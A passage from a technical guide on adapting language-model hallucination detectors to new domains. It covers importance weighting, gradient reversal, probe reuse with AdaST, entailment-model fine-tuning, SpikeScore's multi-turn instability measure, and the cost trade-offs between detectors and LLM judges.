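The method corrects only a change in p(x). It assumes that annotators would label the same text the same way in both settings, and that the old data contain some examples of everything in the new setting. If the old data have no medical examples, weighting cannot make up for their absence. Large weights also reduce the effective sample size. In the example above, 10,000 weighted examples are only about as informative as 2,200 unweighted ones, because the 100 medical examples carry a fifth of the total weight.

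Another approach is to train the detector on features that don't reveal which dataset a text came from. *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) does this for faked audio. In a hallucination detector, a shared network would turn each text into features, one classifier would use them to predict hallucinations, and a second would use them to predict the dataset. The second classifier trains normally, but a "gradient reversal layer" flips its training signal before it reaches the shared network, so the network learns features that make the dataset harder to identify. Texts from the new setting need no hallucination labels, because training uses only their dataset labels.

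Removing information about the dataset from a detector's features can make the detector less accurate when hallucination rates differ. In RAGTruth, 69% of data-to-text responses contain hallucinations, compared with 29% of question-answering responses. If the features had the same distribution for both tasks, the detector would flag the same share of responses in each. It would then misjudge at least 20% of responses, averaged across the two tasks, even with perfect training data.

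A search of research papers up to December 2026 found no test of importance weighting or gradient reversal on hallucination or factual-consistency detection in text. The closest test of aligned features is in *TruthPrInt* (2025), which looks for objects that a model describes but that aren't in the picture. It finds the main directions of variation in the model's hidden states separately for the training and test data, then rotates one set towards the other. The paper reports that this reduces the effect of changing domains.

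O'Neill and colleagues adapted the observer model instead of the probe. They trained it further on 1,000 correct story endings, then refitted the probe on their labelled data. The probe's F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89 with Gemma 2 9B as the observer, and by 0.10 and 0.17 with two smaller observers. The further training still requires some labelling, because someone has to know that the 1,000 endings are correct.

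Correct text alone may not be enough to train a detector. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in an idealised setting, that a detector trained only on correct statements usually can't learn to detect hallucinations, while one also trained on labelled errors can. The training data for O'Neill and colleagues' probe included labelled errors, so their result fits the theory.

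*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes HaloScope, which trains a detector without labelled answers. It uses patterns in a model's activations to sort unlabelled answers into probably true and probably hallucinated, then trains a classifier on these estimated labels. If the strongest pattern reflects the topic of the answers rather than their truth, the classifier will learn to separate answers by topic.

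### What a few labels can do

The simplest use of labels is to reset the threshold, which can be necessary when hallucination rates differ between subjects. In *HalluScan*, 93% of answers to science questions were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions. Thresholds chosen on subjects with many errors gave an F1 of 0.06 on the common-sense questions, about what a detector would get by flagging every answer.

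Choosing a good threshold requires a reasonable number of labelled errors, and labelling answers at random may not find enough. The common-sense set had five errors in 200 answers. At a hallucination rate of 5%, 200 answers would contain about ten errors. If a threshold catches eight of those ten, its true recall could be from about 45% to 97%.

Labels can also help a developer choose among existing detectors. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* recommends collecting labels and retraining for every new subject, but Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection*, reuse probes from other datasets. Their method, AdaST, has four steps:

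1. Train a probe on each old dataset, and another on the labelled questions from the new one.
2. Split the new questions into three groups. Score each group with the old probes and with a new probe trained only on the other two groups.
3. Find the weighted average of these scores that best predicts the labels. No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to 1.
4. Retrain the new probe on all the labelled questions and combine it with the old ones, using those weights.

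The second step stops the new probe from getting too much weight just because it has memorised its own training examples.

Li and colleagues used six question-answering datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. With 25 labelled questions from the new dataset, AdaST improved average AUROC by 6.8% over a probe trained on those questions alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 82.6 with AdaST and 74.1 with the probe. With 50 questions, the averages across five language models were 81.7 and 77.3, and the benefit kept shrinking as more labels were added. At 25 questions, AdaST put most of the weight on probes trained on the other datasets, so it used the labels mainly to choose among them.

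Li and colleagues' 25 questions required 375 labelled answers, because they used three wordings of each question and five answers to each wording. A program labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, so a developer without reference answers would need people to label them. The gain from combining old and new detectors depends on the type of detector. It was only 1.6 points with SinkProbe, which uses a model's attention patterns.

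AdaST leaves the old probes unchanged, so a developer can keep using them in the old settings. Fine-tuning changes the detector itself and may make it worse in those settings. Chundru and Biswas trained DeBERTa on HaluEval and then on SciFact, but they didn't test it on HaluEval again. It is safer to keep a copy of the old version if the detector is still needed for its original purpose.

The number of labels needed for fine-tuning depends heavily on the starting model. When Chundru and Biswas trained DeBERTa on HaluEval, its F1 was 0.01 with 2,100 examples, 0.70 with 5,300 and 0.82 with about 10,500. They conclude that a new domain needs roughly 5,000 labels. Yet PubMedBERT, which was pre-trained on biomedical text, did reasonably well on SciFact with only 484 examples.

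### Teaching an entailment model a new labelling rule

Sometimes a developer knows how the labelling rule differs in the new setting and can build that knowledge into the training data without labelling anything. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) reports that entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another, are too strict for conversation. Given a source that compares American pancakes with Scotch ones, a chatbot said that it loved American pancakes and they were like Scotch ones. Annotators called this faithful, although the source does not entail that the chatbot loves American pancakes.

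Steen and colleagues wrote ten phrases of the kind that annotators ignore. They added a randomly chosen one to each example in ANLI, left the label unchanged, and trained an entailment model further on the new and original examples. They also changed the scoring in two ways. They subtracted the model's probability of contradiction from its probability of entailment, and they averaged 15 runs with different parts of the network switched off at random. The table gives AUROC in per cent on three dialogue datasets, and the average for nine datasets that also cover summaries and paraphrases.

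| Dataset | Original model | Contradiction score | Repeated runs | Added phrases | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialFact | 81.8 | +9.1 | +1.3 | +3.3 | 92.5 |
| Q2 | 79.8 | +6.5 | 0.0 | +4.2 | 89.4 |
| BEGIN | 80.4 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −1.0 | 79.3 |
| Average of nine | 79.8 | +1.9 | +0.8 | +1.6 | 83.2 |

The phrases helped, but the contradiction score helped more on DialFact and Q2. A low entailment score can mean that the source contradicts the response or that it doesn't mention what the response claims. Almost all the responses the model classified as contradictory were unfaithful, but many of those with claims the source didn't mention were acceptable.

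Results on BEGIN got slightly worse, probably because of a shortcut in its data. One of its two generators uses "I" more often and also hallucinates more, so a detector that treats personal remarks as a sign of hallucination does well there.

Adapting the model to dialogue did little harm to its performance on summarisation. Its scores rose on three of the five summarisation datasets and fell by no more than 0.5 points on the other two. The finished detector has 350 million parameters and outperformed an entailment model with 11 billion, which averaged 81.5. Without the repeated runs, it still averages 82.7 with only one pass per response.

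### SpikeScore: watching what happens after the answer

Some methods need no information about the new setting. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) starts from the observation that a language model often wavers when a conversation continues from a wrong answer. For example, one model was asked to divide 14 cookies equally between two guests and answered five each. When told to analyse the problem further, it corrected this to seven, then went back to five and suggested saving the rest.

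Their method, SpikeScore, measures this instability:

1. Train a probe on labelled answers from one dataset. Deng and colleagues use SAPLMA, the small neural network mentioned earlier.
2. Let the language model answer a new question.
3. Continue the conversation with stock prompts until there are 20 answers, counting the first. The prompts start with mild ones such as "Great! Continue." and become more demanding.
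4. Use the probe to give each answer a hallucination score, s₁ to s₂₀.
5. Find the largest value of |sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁|, and flag the original answer if it exceeds a threshold.

The expression in the last step is large when a score jumps and then falls back. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 gives zero. A probe can therefore still work on an unfamiliar subject even if it scores every answer too high, as long as its scores move in the right way.

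Deng and colleagues used six datasets covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics. They trained on each dataset in turn and tested on each of the other five. GPT-4o labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives the average AUROC on the unseen datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (no training) | 0.621 | 0.670 | 0.636 | 0.662 |
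| InterrogateLLM (no training) | 0.650 | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.683 |
| SAPLMA | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| PRISM | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. PRISM uses prompts to make a model's internal states more consistent across subjects. ICR Probe tracks how a model's internal states change from layer to layer.

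SpikeScore and SAPLMA use the same probe, so the gain of 0.18 to 0.21 comes from the extra conversation. The idea also works without a trained probe. Applying it to perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own words, raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.08. But SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe is only about 0.04 on two of the language models and less than 0.01 on the other two.

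Training data matters even for a method designed to transfer. With Llama 3.1 8B, SpikeScore averaged 0.858 after training on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, but 0.745 after training on common-sense questions. The two averages cover slightly different test sets, but InterrogateLLM's scores on the same sets differed by less than 0.01, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

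Deng and colleagues also prove that a hallucinated answer will get a higher SpikeScore than a correct one at least 77.5% of the time if three conditions hold:

- The average score is more than twice as high for hallucinated answers as for correct ones.
- The standard deviation for hallucinated answers is at most 2.5 times that for correct ones.
- The standard deviation for correct answers is at most 20% of their average.

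They checked these conditions with labelled data from their six datasets, so the proof guarantees nothing about a seventh.

In a further test, detectors trained on CoQA scored answers that the models gave to RAGTruth questions using retrieved passages. SpikeScore's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for ICR Probe. These figures aren't comparable with the RAGTruth scores in earlier sections, because the models generated new answers that RAGTruth's human labels don't apply to.

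The method is fairly robust to changes in the conversation. Different random choices of prompts changed AUROC by at most about 0.02. An instruction never to contradict the user had a similarly small effect, partly because the models often stopped following it after four or five turns.

The main drawback is that the language model has to write 19 more answers for every answer it checks, and these may be longer than the original because many of the prompts ask for more detail. The conversation can't be shortened much without lowering AUROC, which usually levels off only after 15 to 20 turns. Much longer conversations can also lower AUROC slightly, because even a conversation that began with a correct answer may eventually go wrong. SpikeScore with a trained probe also needs access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

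### Adapt a detector or prompt a judge?

Deng and colleagues didn't compare SpikeScore with a strong external judge, the obvious alternative for a developer without labels. Their only prompted baseline, which asked each small model how confident it was, scored close to chance. A capable judge that reasons before answering is probably the better default, because such judges did well on unfamiliar data in earlier sections. SpikeScore and ICR Probe make more sense when the text can't leave the developer's own computers and no strong model runs there.

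With a few hundred labels, it is usually best to use the first ones for testing. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers based on the output of software tools, compares the relevant options: a prompted GPT-4o, a detector fine-tuned on other data, and one fine-tuned on the target data. If the prompted model is accurate enough and the volume is low, there is little reason to train a detector.

At high volume, the price of each check matters, and a small detector such as MiniCheck is far cheaper to run than a large judge. Suppose a judge costs 1p per response, a small detector costs almost nothing, and a label costs £2. Adapting the detector with 500 labels then costs £1,000, which the savings from replacing the judge would cover after about 100,000 responses, provided the detector is about as accurate.

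A developer can also use both, with the detector as a first filter. If 500 of 10,000 responses contain hallucinations, the detector from the start of this section flags 1,350 responses, including 400 of those 500. The judge then checks only the flagged responses, which cuts its cost by 86% but leaves the other 100 hallucinations unchecked. Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more of them but also send more clean responses to the judge.
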